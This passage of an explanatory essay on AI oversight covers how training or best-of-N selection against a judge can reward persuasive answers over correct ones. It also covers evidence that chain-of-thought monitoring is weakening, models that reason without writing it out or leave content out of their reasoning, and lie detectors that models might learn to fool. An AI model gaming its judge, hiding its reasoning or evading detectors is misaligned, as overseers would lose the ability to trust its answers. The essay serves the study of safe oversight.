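A simple example shows how the answers could improve while the verdicts deteriorated. Suppose 90% of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 10% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Only 19% of its verdicts are correct, but a right solution is still five times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the proposer keeps learning to be right. A doctor who relied on these verdicts would reject nearly everything, including most of the good advice.

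The results come from one random seed for each kind of training, so the exact curves may not repeat. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own experiment used harder problems and a more capable model. That may be why debate kept their judge reliable for longer, although the word limits probably helped too.

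### Picking the best-scoring answer

Training is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated it in 2026 with a method called best-of-*N*. A model writes *N* answers, the judge scores them, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. As *N* grows, selection more strongly favours answers the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. If one answer in 100 contains a trick that earns the top score, the best of 20 will contain it 18% of the time.

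The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write and criticise answers, and a smaller Qwen model as the judge. They covered 28 questions drawn from programming tasks, formal proofs in Lean and visual puzzles. For each question, the researchers generated 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500.

On the programming tasks, going from one answer to the best of 20 raised the judge's scores but lowered true accuracy. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A judge's scores can therefore rise whether accuracy improves or declines, depending on the kind of question. Adding a critic removed the decline on the programming tasks. Adding a reply to the critic helped further with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the Lean proofs.

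Using the most persuasive critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who found in early tests that a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone and concluded that the critic has to train along with the solver. Both findings could be right, because picking the best of 20 applies far less pressure than a long training run. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic may start to matter only once the answers begin to exploit the ordinary one. The study's 28 questions may also have been too few to reveal a small benefit.

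All three teams used tasks with known answers because they couldn't otherwise have measured when accuracy fell. The attempt to train a prover and an estimator, described in the previous section, also used such tasks. The developers of a medical adviser would see the scores rise but have no measure of accuracy to compare them with. Kenton and colleagues expect that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions with no objective answer.

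These experiments also measure correctness rather than honesty. A model that impersonates the judge may not know the right answer. The experiments show that training against a judge can reward something other than the truth, as Christiano predicted, but they don't show a model hiding what it knows.

### Looking past the answer

If training has made the answers less informative, people can look for evidence that the training didn't reward. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can search it for signs that the model believes something different from what it answers, such as a note that the examiner won't ask about gene variants. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends this kind of monitoring but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. If developers reward reasoning for looking honest, they train the system to produce honest-looking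 reasoning, which makes the reasoning less informative too.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this evidence is getting weaker. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are declining. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are declining faster than AISI had expected.

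凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. It puts the limit for earlier models at about six minutes. A system that can do this much unwritten reasoning could work out what the examiner wants to hear and leave no trace.

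Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. So if the reasoning doesn't mention the variant, that is weak evidence that the system doesn't know about it, though a mention is still good evidence that it does.

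Developers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. One method, which needs no labeled answers, searches them for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. But the examiner's beliefs also fit that description, so the pattern might track what the examiner believes rather than what the model believes. Other detectors look for lies directly. In 2026 tests by Cooney and colleagues, those that didn't read the model's reasoning did much worse on models that had learned to lie in training than on models told to lie. A developer who rewarded a system for passing such a detector might also teach it to change its activations while still giving the same false answer.
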